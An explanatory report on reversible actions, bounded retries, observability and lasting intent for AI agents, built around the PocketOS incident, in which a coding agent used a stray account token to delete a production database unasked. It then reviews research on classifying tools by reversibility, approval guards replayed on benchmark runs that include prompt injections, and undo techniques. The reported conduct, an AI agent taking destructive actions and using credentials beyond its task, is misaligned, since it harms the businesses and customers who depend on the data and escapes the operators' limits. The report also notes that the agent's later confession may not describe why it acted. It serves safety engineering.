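# Reversible actions, bounded retries, observability and lasting intent for AI agents that change live systems

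## How agents act on live systems, and what went wrong at PocketOS

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends or somebody stops it. A chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Companies now have agents deploy software, edit databases and repair cloud services, so a mistake can affect a system while people are using it.

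The model in an agent produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, such as a terminal command or a request to a web service, which names a piece of software and its inputs in a fixed format. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the call, runs it, and adds the output to the model's next input. The harness also keeps records and enforces whatever limits its makers built into it. A rule in the model's instructions is more input text, which usually shapes what the model does but sometimes fails to, while a rule built into the harness or the service that receives the call is code that can refuse to carry it out.

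Software teams normally keep more than one copy of what they build. Staging is a copy for rehearsing changes, and no customer depends on it. The live system, also called production, is the copy in real use, where a change affects users or data at once. The two are only as separate as the team makes them. If a password or identifier works in both, an action meant for staging can reach production.

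Programs get through such barriers with access tokens. A token is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests the service accepts from other programs). Anyone who holds the string can do whatever the token allows, and the service can't tell from the string alone whether a person, a script or an agent sent it. A token's permissions therefore set the maximum blast radius of an action, meaning everything the action could damage if it goes wrong.

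Four safeguards from ordinary engineering apply here. Reversible actions let whoever took them fully restore the earlier state. Bounded retries limit how many times an agent may try again after a failure. Observability is how well a person or program can work out a system's internal state from its outputs, including what a change is about to affect. Lasting intent is a written record of the agent's goal, limits and progress, kept outside its conversation so that it survives from one session to the next.

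In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of a small American company called PocketOS. The case is useful for seeing where reversible actions, bounded retries, observability and lasting intent were present or missing, because the company and its hosting provider both published detailed accounts, which disagree in places.

### The deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The company hosted its systems on Railway, a cloud provider. Almost everything known about the agent's steps comes from Crane's post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published on 25 April, the day after the event.

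The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It set out to fix this credential mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a disk that keeps its contents when the service using it restarts, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.

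The agent then ran a single command that used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway's API a *volumeDelete* instruction with a volume's identifier. That volume held the live database. The API carried out the instruction without a confirmation step. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds.

How a fix meant for staging hit production is less clear than most retellings suggest. The published command names a volume but no environment. In *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written some months earlier, Railway employee Abdelwahab shows that the dashboard's delete code looks up a volume by both its identifier and its environment, so one identifier can apparently refer to disks in more than one environment. The agent may have taken an identifier from staging and sent it without specifying the environment, but neither Crane nor Railway settles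 the point.

The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, but their reservations were no longer on file. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment system kept billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could get the data back.

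### Why a token for domains could delete a database

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's public reply by Abdelwahab, lists four ways to authenticate against its API. An account token reaches everything in a user's account, across every workspace (a team's shared area) the user belongs to. A workspace token reaches one workspace. A project token reaches one project and can be narrower still. OAuth, a login scheme meant for third-party apps, grants only what the user has approved on a consent screen. The token in the stray file was an account token, the broadest of the four.

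Crane claimed that Railway's tokens have no scope by operation, environment or resource, and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it has the unlimited power of a Unix administrator account. Railway's *Public API* documentation, as of December 2026, suggests this is about half right. A project token works in one environment of one project, so a staging token could not have authenticated a request against production. But the three types of token that users can create in the dashboard differ only in where they work, and none allows changes to domains while refusing deletions, as Crane needed. Users have asked for something similar. In a forum thread that mariocodesforfun opened about read-only access, another customer wanted a read-only token for peace of mind when using Railway's command-line tool with AI agents.

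Abdelwahab concedes that the right scope existed but that Railway's own screens made the broad account token the easiest choice. Part of the reason may be that, according to the documentation, a user gets an account token by picking "No workspace" from a list, which sounds like the option that grants less access.

Railway prefers to keep tokens off the disk altogether. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI tools to services, has the user log in through a browser, choose which workspaces and projects the agent may reach, and receive a short-lived token. With this setup, there would have been no stray file holding a token. Abdelwahab goes further and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" there because the server offers only predefined tools. That is too strong, because an agent can still make a wrong call with one of those tools.

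### Where the backups went, and how the data came back

PocketOS had backups, but they disappeared from view together with the volume. Crane says Railway keeps a volume's backups in the volume itself, which would mean that anything that destroys the volume destroys them too. Railway's documentation supports the claim that wiping a volume also removes its backups. In December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". When a customer asked under Railway's forum post *Volume Backups* how backups would help after deleting a volume, the company's reply began "It doesn't".

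These backups are incremental and copy-on-write, so each one stores only the data that has changed and shares the rest with the volume. They are quick to make and take up little space, and they help after a botched edit to the data, but they are no use if the disk is lost.

In Abdelwahab's account, however, at least one copy of the data survived, although the customer could no longer see it. The API call set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups off-site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost, whether or not the customer has set up any backups.

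On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used.

This recovery hardly counts as an undo. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used the same call, *volumeDelete*, and lost the wrong volume. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how two volumes attached at the same location kept a database from starting, and how the customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends with no data recovered. At PocketOS, the recovery progressed once Crane had reached the chief executive,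 Railway spokesperson Sarah Bedell told Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. She attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who believed somebody else was already working on the ticket. Recovery that depends on the provider's staff and on whose attention the customer can get is worth having, but nobody can build a procedure on it.

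### Delayed deletes and staged changes

Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their services by hand, already had an undo for volume deletions.

The dashboard collects edits into a list of staged changes (unrelated to the staging environment), shows the user how the proposed configuration differs from the current one, and applies nothing until the user presses deploy. When the list includes a destructive change, Railway's server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for two-factor authentication if the account has it switched on.

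After a volume deletion passes those checks, Railway's code stamps the volume with a time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. If a cancel signal arrives before then, the code clears the stamp and restores the volume. Otherwise, a separate process destroys the disk. The wait runs on Temporal, a workflow engine that records every step, so a crash or restart does not lose track of it. If something fails along the way, the code resets the volume's state and reports the error.

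In the version Abdelwahab published before the incident, the function that starts this process deletes immediately if the caller has not requested a delay, or if the request lacks a user or the identifier of a staged change. A bare API call involves no staged change. It is not public whether *volumeDelete* went through this exact function, but the behaviour matches, as the employee who answered antjanlaban explained that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard.

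Within days, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that the company delays deleting the backups too. These delays would have almost completely solved the problem at PocketOS, because Crane noticed the loss and was writing to Railway within ten minutes.

The remedy, however, covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping one, which empties the disk and leaves it in place. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a thread started after a customer accidentally replaced a database volume on 7 May, the reply mentions the 48-hour window for a deleted volume but offers no similar way to recover a wiped one. In a later guide to Postgres, a widely used database system, Railway recommends logical dumps as the layer that the customer controls from end to end. A logical dump exports the database's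 contents to a file, which the customer can keep somewhere else.

### The "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it, and the reply made the story famous. It quotes an instruction never to guess, states that the agent had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, lists the checks the agent had skipped, and ends with an admission that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and much of the press coverage did the same.

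The agent's explanation is a poor guide to why it deleted the database. When a user asks a question that implies fault, the model generates an answer from its input, which includes the conversation so far, the rules, the command and its result, and the question itself. An apologetic list of broken rules is a very likely continuation of that material. The model has no memory of why it made the earlier call beyond what the conversation contains, so a sentence like "I guessed" may or may not describe the process that led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating the details with caution for this reason. The log of tool calls between the credential error and the deletion would be evidence of the cause, but Crane's post reproduces only the last call.

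The text does show a gap in the wording of the rules. The instruction it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a web request that deletes a disk is not a git command, so the rule covered the deletion only by analogy. People draw that analogy easily, but a model may not, and a filter that matches commands by name will not.

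### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. Crane complained that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, yet its agent deleted the data even though PocketOS had paid for the flagship model and written explicit safety rules. Crane criticized Railway for allowing deletion without confirmation, losing backups along with the disk, issuing tokens with overly broad permissions, and promoting a server for AI agents with the same design flaws one day before the deletion. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, and wants providers to publish how fast they will recover lost data. Crane's most widely applicable demand is that rules in a model's instructions never be the only safety layer, because they cannot force the model to comply.

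Bedell, speaking for Railway, described a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions and called a legacy endpoint, an old API address without the newer delay. Abdelwahab gave a milder account, in which the request carried a valid token and the API did what it would have done for any deployment script, which is the behavior such scripts rely on. The word "legacy" is hard to reconcile with the earlier thread, in which a Railway employee quoted the company's current API documentation to show that the permanent deletion was working as described. According to Crane, Cooper's first reaction was that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", although a member of Cooper's staff had explained to a customer less than two weeks earlier that it was.

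Others mostly blamed PocketOS. One person in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* wrote that anyone who does not leave a production key in a random file should be fine. David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry, told Chandler that the problem lies deeper, because language models predict the next piece of text and the industry's "guardrails" are patches added afterwards. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

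Each of these points has some merit, but they don't carry equal weight. The forum critic is right that the token should not have been there. Crane agrees, and says PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone there known what it could do. Gerard's point, if true, is a reason to put the protection somewhere other than the model. The antjanlaban case counts against treating this as purely an AI failure, because the poster describes the mistake as their own and it had the same result. The agent took a bad action, but it became a lost weekend for dozens of small businesses' customers because the API gave no way to undo it. Crane seems to have moved toward this view. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that by 29 April the data was back and Crane was still "bullish" on AI.

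Alexey Grigorev drew a similar lesson from an earlier accident. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, Grigorev's education site. According to Chandler, Grigorev admitted relying too heavily on the agent, and every preventive step afterwards was a change to the infrastructure: more backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and deletion protection.

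### Which safeguard fits which step

The deletion needed several things to go wrong in a row, and a different safeguard applies at each point.

| Step | Safeguard | What it would have done | State on 24 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A login problem in staging turns into a deletion nobody asked for | Lasting intent | Hold the limits "staging only, no deletions" outside the conversation, with the harness checking each call against them | Safety rules existed as text for the model |
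| The agent gets past the login problem with a token from another file | Bounded retries | Treat a failed login as a reason to stop and tell a person, with no further attempts by other means | No such stop took effect |
| The call names a volume by its identifier alone | Observability | Show the environment and the services that use the volume before anything happens | The API deleted without showing either |
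| The deletion takes effect | Reversible actions | Keep the volume for 48 hours and email the administrators | Available on the dashboard, absent from the API |

Bounded retries have the weakest case here, because they usually limit the number of attempts and the agent needed only one. A single deletion would not have exceeded the request limits Railway lists for its API either, which run to thousands an hour for paying customers. The version in the table stretches the idea by limiting the number of different ways an agent may try to get around a refusal.

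Lasting intent would have worked only if it was enforced. PocketOS had written down its rules, and they were in the model's input, but that was not enough. The harness would also have needed to recognise that a curl command with a deletion in its body broke the "no deletions" rule, which is hard when an agent can run any command. Observability helps only if someone acts on the information. If the API had replied that the volume held production data, the agent might or might not have stopped.

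The delay is different because it does not depend on the agent behaving any better. With it, the same wrong call, made with the same overly broad token, would have led to an email and a button for restoring the volume. A narrower token would have worked as well, but it limits blast radius, which is not one of the four topics of this report.

Later cases were similar. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 passed the address of a live database to a tool that was meant for disposable databases and empties any database it is given. The tool emptied all 22 tables of a personal project, most of which the developer could rebuild from backups and other sources. In October, the finished edit of a season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge* disappeared from a production company's server, and the premiere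 moved to 2027. Anonymous sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

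## Which actions can be undone

At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's 48-hour delay covered disks deleted through the dashboard but not through the API, so whether deleting a disk can be undone depends on where, how and in what circumstances it happens.

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) gives a definition of reversible actions for automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and it removes some facts and adds others. The state that results from running action a in state s is written a[s]. The action is reversible over a set of states S if one fixed sequence of actions, the reverse plan, leads from a[s] back to s for every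 s in S where the action can run. If the reverse plan is a single action, that action is the inverse of a.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on S, the set of states it might start from. One of the paper's toy worlds has a single fact, which could stand for a setting that is on or off, and two actions. Switching off can run only when the setting is on, so switching it back on always reverses it. Switching on can run at any time. If the setting was off, switching it off again restores the earlier state. If it was already on, switching on changed nothing, and switching it off afterwards leaves it in a different state from before. No single reverse plan covers both cases, so switching on is reversible over the states where the setting is off, but not over all states. Similarly, if an agent adds a user to a group they already belong to, removing them later to undo the change doesn't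 restore the earlier state.

Finding a plan that undoes an action is hard even in planning worlds. Deciding whether such a plan of reasonable length exists for all states is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method, and restricting the question to a chosen set of states makes it harder still. Live systems also lack the complete list of every action's effects that planning worlds provide.

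Many actions have no exact inverse but are compensable, meaning that some later action leads to a state that the people affected accept in place of the old one. After a refund, the customer has the money back, but the statement shows two transactions and the shop may have paid a fee. An action is irreversible if it has neither an inverse nor an acceptable compensation. *Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the same three classes to agents that operate graphical interfaces. It classes ticking a box on an unsubmitted form as reversible, a mistaken notification as compensable by a cancellation message, and completing a financial settlement as irreversible.

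### The agent's memory and the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is its context, meaning the instructions, reasoning and results that the harness feeds to the model. The world state is whatever the agent's actions have changed outside. Context is stored text, so cutting everything after step 8 puts the agent back exactly where it was at step 8. The world goes back only if the actions taken since then happen to have inverses. (The time and computing spent are gone either way.)

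Rolling back only an agent's memory can make things worse. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns an agent and its working files to an earlier point, but it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, found that agents restored to a checkpoint repeated actions they had already completed, because the outside service still had a record of those actions but the agents no longer knew about them.

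Zhai and colleagues studied users who change their minds halfway through a task, but their argument applies equally to mistakes. When an earlier action conflicts with what the user now wants, there is nothing to undo if the action only read something. If it has an inverse, the agent must run the inverse. If it is only compensable, the agent must compensate for it, however well it plans. If it is irreversible, no plan can fully satisfy the new request. They present this as a proposition with a proof, though it follows almost at once from the definitions. In practice, this means that only better tools, such as a booking service with a free cancellation period, can make actions easier to undo, because a better model cannot change what an action requires once it has been taken.

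They tested the idea on three simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps: organizing an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. Right after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action, the test program sent a revision that contradicted it. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. Their method finds the earliest of these actions that conflicts with the new request, compensates from there on, and keeps everything before it. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, a second instance of the model scored the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07, close to the 3.17 for compensating everything and starting again, and it discarded 0.78 finished steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a restart. Agents that knew about the revision from the beginning averaged 3.79, and agents that ignored it averaged 1.99.

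The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. Tasks with a lower ratio should be harder to revise. As expected, the gap between the method and the agents with advance knowledge grew from 0.19 points to 0.77 when the ratio fell from 1 to 0.75. At lower ratios, the results table shows the gap shrinking again, but the text reports the opposite, so the trend is unclear. The ratio is also a crude measure because it counts tools rather than calls. An agent with one payment tool among ten has the same ratio whether it pays once in a hundred steps or at every step.

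### Four classes and five

The most detailed attempt to classify real tools is *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), by Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore. It uses five classes and suggests a rule for how freely an agent may act in each. The classes line up with the four of Zhai and colleagues except in one row.

| What recovery takes | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Suggested rule in the five-class scheme |
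|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the world did not change | I, "idempotent" | R0, no effect | Act alone |
| Exact restoration | R, reversible | R1, restorable | Act, then notify |
| A substitute that people accept, at a known and limited cost | K, compensable | R2, compensable | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | No class of its own | R3, hard to recover | Ask every time |
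| No recovery exists | X, irreversible | R4, irreversible | Never act alone |

The label "idempotent" is misleading in Zhai and colleagues' classification. They reserve it for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database, but the formula they give expresses the ordinary computing meaning, that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file satisfies the formula, since a second deletion changes nothing more, so anyone who sorted tools by it would group deletions with harmless actions. The ordinary meaning is the one that matters for repeating a request safely.

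The schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. A correction can fix a party invitation with the wrong date but not a leaked password, so the second classification is safer for deciding what an agent may do unsupervised.

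Waghmare and Sufi relax their rule for side effects that are only notifications. When editing a shared ticket emails its followers, for example, the class depends on whether the edit itself is recoverable. They concede that a stricter reader would rate many such tools higher.

R3 covers any action that needs another person's help to undo. By rule, it also covers changes to access rights, credentials and availability. The PocketOS data loss belongs here because the company needed Railway's staff to get its data back.

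A call's class describes what it does when it works as intended, so the scheme doesn't cover broken tools. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. Unrecognized calls count as R4. A rule can lower the class for particular inputs, but it should identify a form known to be safe, not just check that alarming words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading, can still call a function that writes.

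### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi reserve R1 for cases that meet three conditions.

An agent can undo an action only if the full earlier state is saved, either in a version history the agent can reach or in a copy made before the action. The agent must also have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's intervention. It can't undo the action if an outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

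PocketOS fails the second condition. An audit log often fails it too, because it may record exactly what a value used to be but provide no way to restore it. A public post deleted a minute later meets the first two conditions but fails the third.

A company can move an action into R1 by arranging for a copy beforehand. The harness must then confirm that the copy exists before it allows the call, and if copying fails, the action returns to its original class. A copy protects only what it contains, so saving a private file does not make a payment in the same step reversible. A company cannot lower the class of a disclosure this way. The classifier that Waghmare and Sufi published does not make the copies or check that they are complete, so whoever deploys it must do both.

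Whether an action can be undone doesn't measure how bad it is. An agent can compensate for a wrongly cancelled flight by booking another, but the passenger may still miss a funeral.

### How 536 real tools sort

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Of these tools, 333 change nothing (R0). The other 203 comprise 31 labeled R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the tools that change something are therefore in the worst class.

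That share probably overstates the danger of a typical call. Each tool gets a label for the broadest thing it can do, so a tool that runs any database command is R4 even if an agent uses it to correct a spelling mistake. The count also gives every tool the same weight, regardless of how often agents call it.

The labels are unreliable. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, including every one in R1 and R2, and rated all but two, both from the payment company Stripe, for which there was too little evidence. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six lower. The review was also not independent. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the tools only approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. At least one proposal wrongly treated a browser search tool as harmless, overlooking its option to write a file.

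The disagreements cluster in the middle of the scale. At the two ends, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with only 17 of 80 in R1, R2 and R3. Agreement was lowest in R1, where only one of 31 tools matched, 15 moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This matters because R1 is the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen the change, who is able to carry out the recovery, and whether a possible failure counts. These are nearly the same as the three conditions, which suggests that a tool's name and description often don't contain the information needed to apply those conditions.

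### The tools' own safety hints

The official schema of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets tools describe their risks with four optional yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive or merely add something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. A missing hint defaults to the more dangerous answer. The schema has separate fields for read-only and idempotent, which avoids the confusion over class I. It has no field for an inverse, a compensation, a deadline for undoing a change or the person with authority to undo it.

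A tool's author writes its hints. Under the schema, programs should never base decisions on hints from untrusted servers. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a flag is to a program that cannot trust it, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The project decided to call every flag a hint and let each program decide how much weight to give it.

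Many tools also lack hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had none, and that each server annotated either all of its tools or none of them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools, many of them from a single publisher. About two thirds had a value for the destructive hint, but most of these were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

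An action correctly labelled "destructive" may or may not be reversible. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), human labellers disagreed about whether five of 60 tools were destructive. All five performed actions that the labellers considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. An article on a development copy of the project's site, MCP blog (2026), suggested a separate hint for reversibility, which would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. The post on the official blog three days later lists five open proposals for new annotations, none of them under that name.

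Waghmare and Sufi measured how much of their scheme the existing hints could reproduce. They translated read-only into R0, open-world changes into R4, and closed-world changes into R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints translates to R2. Of the 481 tools with hints to compare, 363 had translations that matched the registry, but most of those were read-only tools. Among the 178 tools that the registry lists as changing something, 83 matched.

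When the two differed, the hints were usually more cautious, with 85 translations rated higher than in the registry and 33 lower. If an agent must ask for approval at R2 or above, using the hints instead of the registry changes the outcome for 61 tools, with 20 no longer needing approval and 41 newly needing it. Ten tools are read-only according to their hints but irreversible according to the registry. At least one source is wrong about each of these, and because the registry is so contested, it isn't clear which.

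### Replaying recorded runs

To see how the classes would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi counted where different policies would have stopped to ask for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from two public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, some tasks contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. In τ²-bench, agents serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The runs included 1,209 without an attack and 949 with an injection.

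The policies included one that requires confirmation before every change, one that requires it only for high-severity actions, and a session guard that uses the reversibility classes and also tracks the session. Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats a call that could send data out as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

| Policy | Approval requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 |
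|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Every change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes did not reduce interruptions, although Waghmare and Sufi had hoped they would. The guard made nine more requests in total than the policy of asking before every change, and both averaged about 1.6 per run. Nearly all the requests came from the customer-service runs, where the two policies produced the same number. This would be expected if almost every change these agents make falls in R2 or above. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent succeeded, 119 would have gone through without a request under the guard, 118 under the every-change rule and 312 under the high-severity rule.

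Making copies in advance hardly helped. The agents appended text to files 59 times, and the conditions for making a private copy were met in 15 of those cases. In simulation, the copies restored all 15 files exactly. This made 15 approval requests unnecessary, but 14 of them were in runs with a planted instruction.

The figure of 29 out of 29 covers only those of the 47 successful attacks that could be tied to a particular action. The guard stops 11 more actions than asking before every change would, but only if fetching a web page counts as an action that can leak data. It can, since the address an agent requests may contain information for whoever runs the site. If a web visit counts as ordinary reading, the guard stops 18, the same as the simpler rule.

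All the runs come from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current ones. The replay also keeps counting past the point where a real refusal would have changed the rest of the run, and it cannot show what people would have answered. Only a modest result holds despite these limits, which is that sorting changes by reversibility did not reduce the number of questions people would be asked on ordinary tasks.

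### When a colleague has worked in the meantime

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments on files, Git and databases show that restoring the earlier state can be the wrong goal when undoing an action.

In the file test, the harness saved a copy of a text file, an agent edited the file, and in some cases someone else then edited it too. The test covered three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the saved copy. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and undoes only the agent's changes.

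| Second person's edit | Put the copy back | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Their work erased | Stops, their work kept | Agent's edit removed, their work kept |
| On the same line | Their work erased | Stops, their work kept | Stops, their work kept |

Each outcome was the same for all four versions of the file. Restoring the saved copy is an exact inverse in the planners' sense because it reproduces the starting state byte for byte, so it also deletes the colleague's paragraph. In a fourth scenario, the harness could not save a copy, so the edit fell back to R4 and did not run.

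Undoing a Git commit went wrong in two cases. The registry labels committing as R1 because a "soft reset" moves the branch back by one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked after an ordinary commit. After a commit that completed a merge, the branch and files returned to their earlier state, but Git's record that a merge was in progress did not come back. The more serious problem occurs when a colleague commits after the agent. The reset then removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place, though the colleague's work is recoverable because the file stays on disk. A check that refuses to reset unless the latest commit is the agent's own prevents this.

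The database tests used SQLite, a small database system that stores everything in one file. Creating a table and then dropping it restored the database, except that an empty internal table remained if the dropped table had numbered its rows automatically. This leftover is harmless and fits the registry's R2 label. In another test, someone added a row before the undo. Dropping the table deleted that row and returned the database to its exact starting state, so a test that compares the states before and after would report a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

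The database's built-in rollback command could not undo a changed value, because the tool saves each change permanently before it reports back. Restoring a saved copy of the old value worked, provided the reversing command took effect only if the row still held what the agent had written. When a colleague had changed another row, the undo worked and kept that change, but when the colleague had changed the same row, the command matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

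These tests are small and hand-picked, with two or four variants each, and the changes happened strictly one after another. They show that the loss can happen and how to prevent it, but not how often it happens. Other work describes the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that rolling back two established file systems, ZFS and WAFL, discards everything written after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. The survey of agent frameworks by Zheng and colleagues includes a complaint that undo in Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, reverted the work of unrelated agents.

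The better goal is selective undo, which aims for the state that would exist if the mistaken action had never happened but every later action had. *Baseline* (2025), a system for versioning data, computes the inverse of the old operation and then adjusts it to the present state. If somebody has since written to the same place, undoing the earlier write does nothing. *EvoUndo* (2026) applies selective undo to changes that agents make to their own harness. It counts a full rollback as a failure if it loses a later valid change, even when it restores the old snapshot exactly. Across its 300 test tasks, selective methods did worse when the later change fell in the same part of the data. In such cases someone has to decide whose version to keep, because computing an inverse cannot settle that.

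### Action, system and moment

The tianpan.co blog post *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* argues that reversibility is a property of the system an action acts on, not of the action itself. The last of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments supports this. They typed a draft into a web form, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab restored the text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A rich-text editor that had saved nothing came back empty in all three browsers, while a form that saved every keystroke to the browser's local storage recovered the full draft in all three. The registry gives closing a tab a single label, R3, even though the result depended on the browser and the form.

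Whether an action can be undone depends on the moment as well as on the action and the system. In the Git test, a command could safely undo a commit until a colleague committed to the same repository, after which the same command undid the wrong thing. The chance to undo can also expire without anyone doing anything, as it does when Railway's 48 hours end. The planners' definition covers all three factors. It includes the action a, the other actions available to reverse it, which depend on the system and the agent's permissions, and the set of states S, which fixes the moment. Calling a tool "reversible" describes only the action and leaves out the system and the moment.

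A guard can check whether an action is reversible at that moment by reading the current state before each call. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a guard in *POLAR*. It has five tiers, one of which counts an action as reversible only while a stated condition holds in the current data. The guard searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. They tested it on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with six fairly small models. With the guard, the four weaker models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it helped in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type.

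The analysis of reversibility probably wasn't what helped. In a separate comparison on airline tasks, a stripped-down version of the guard that refused nearly every change gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. On shop tasks, the guard often did harm. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls the guard blocked most often there were returns and exchanges, which are hard to undo but may be what the customer asked for.

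## How undo is built

The guard that Kang and colleagues built looked for a sequence of actions that would undo a call, but it could only choose among actions the system already offered. Someone has to build those actions, and most of that work has to be done before the agent makes a mistake. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for keeping several agents from interfering with one another, gives the example of DROP DATABASE, which deletes an entire database. The command also destroys the information needed to reverse it, so a program can't work out how to undo it afterwards.

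This table lists the four main techniques engineers use to build undo, from the one that leaves the least trace of the mistake to the one that leaves the most.

| Technique | What the system does at the time of the action | How the undo works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed effect | Records the request and waits | Cancels the request | Stops working when the delay ends |
| Snapshot | Saves a copy of the whole state first | Puts the whole copy back | Erases later work, including other people's |
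| Log of inverse operations | Saves whatever it needs to reverse this one change | Runs the inverses, newest first | Misses any effect that the log does not cover |
| Compensating action | Lets the action take full effect | Runs a new action that makes up for the old one | Leaves traces and may cost money |

### Delaying the effect

Railway's 48-hour wait is a soft delete, in which the system hides the data at once but destroys it later. Drafts work similarly for messages, and staged changes for configuration. Cancelling works well in these cases because nobody outside has seen or acted on anything yet.

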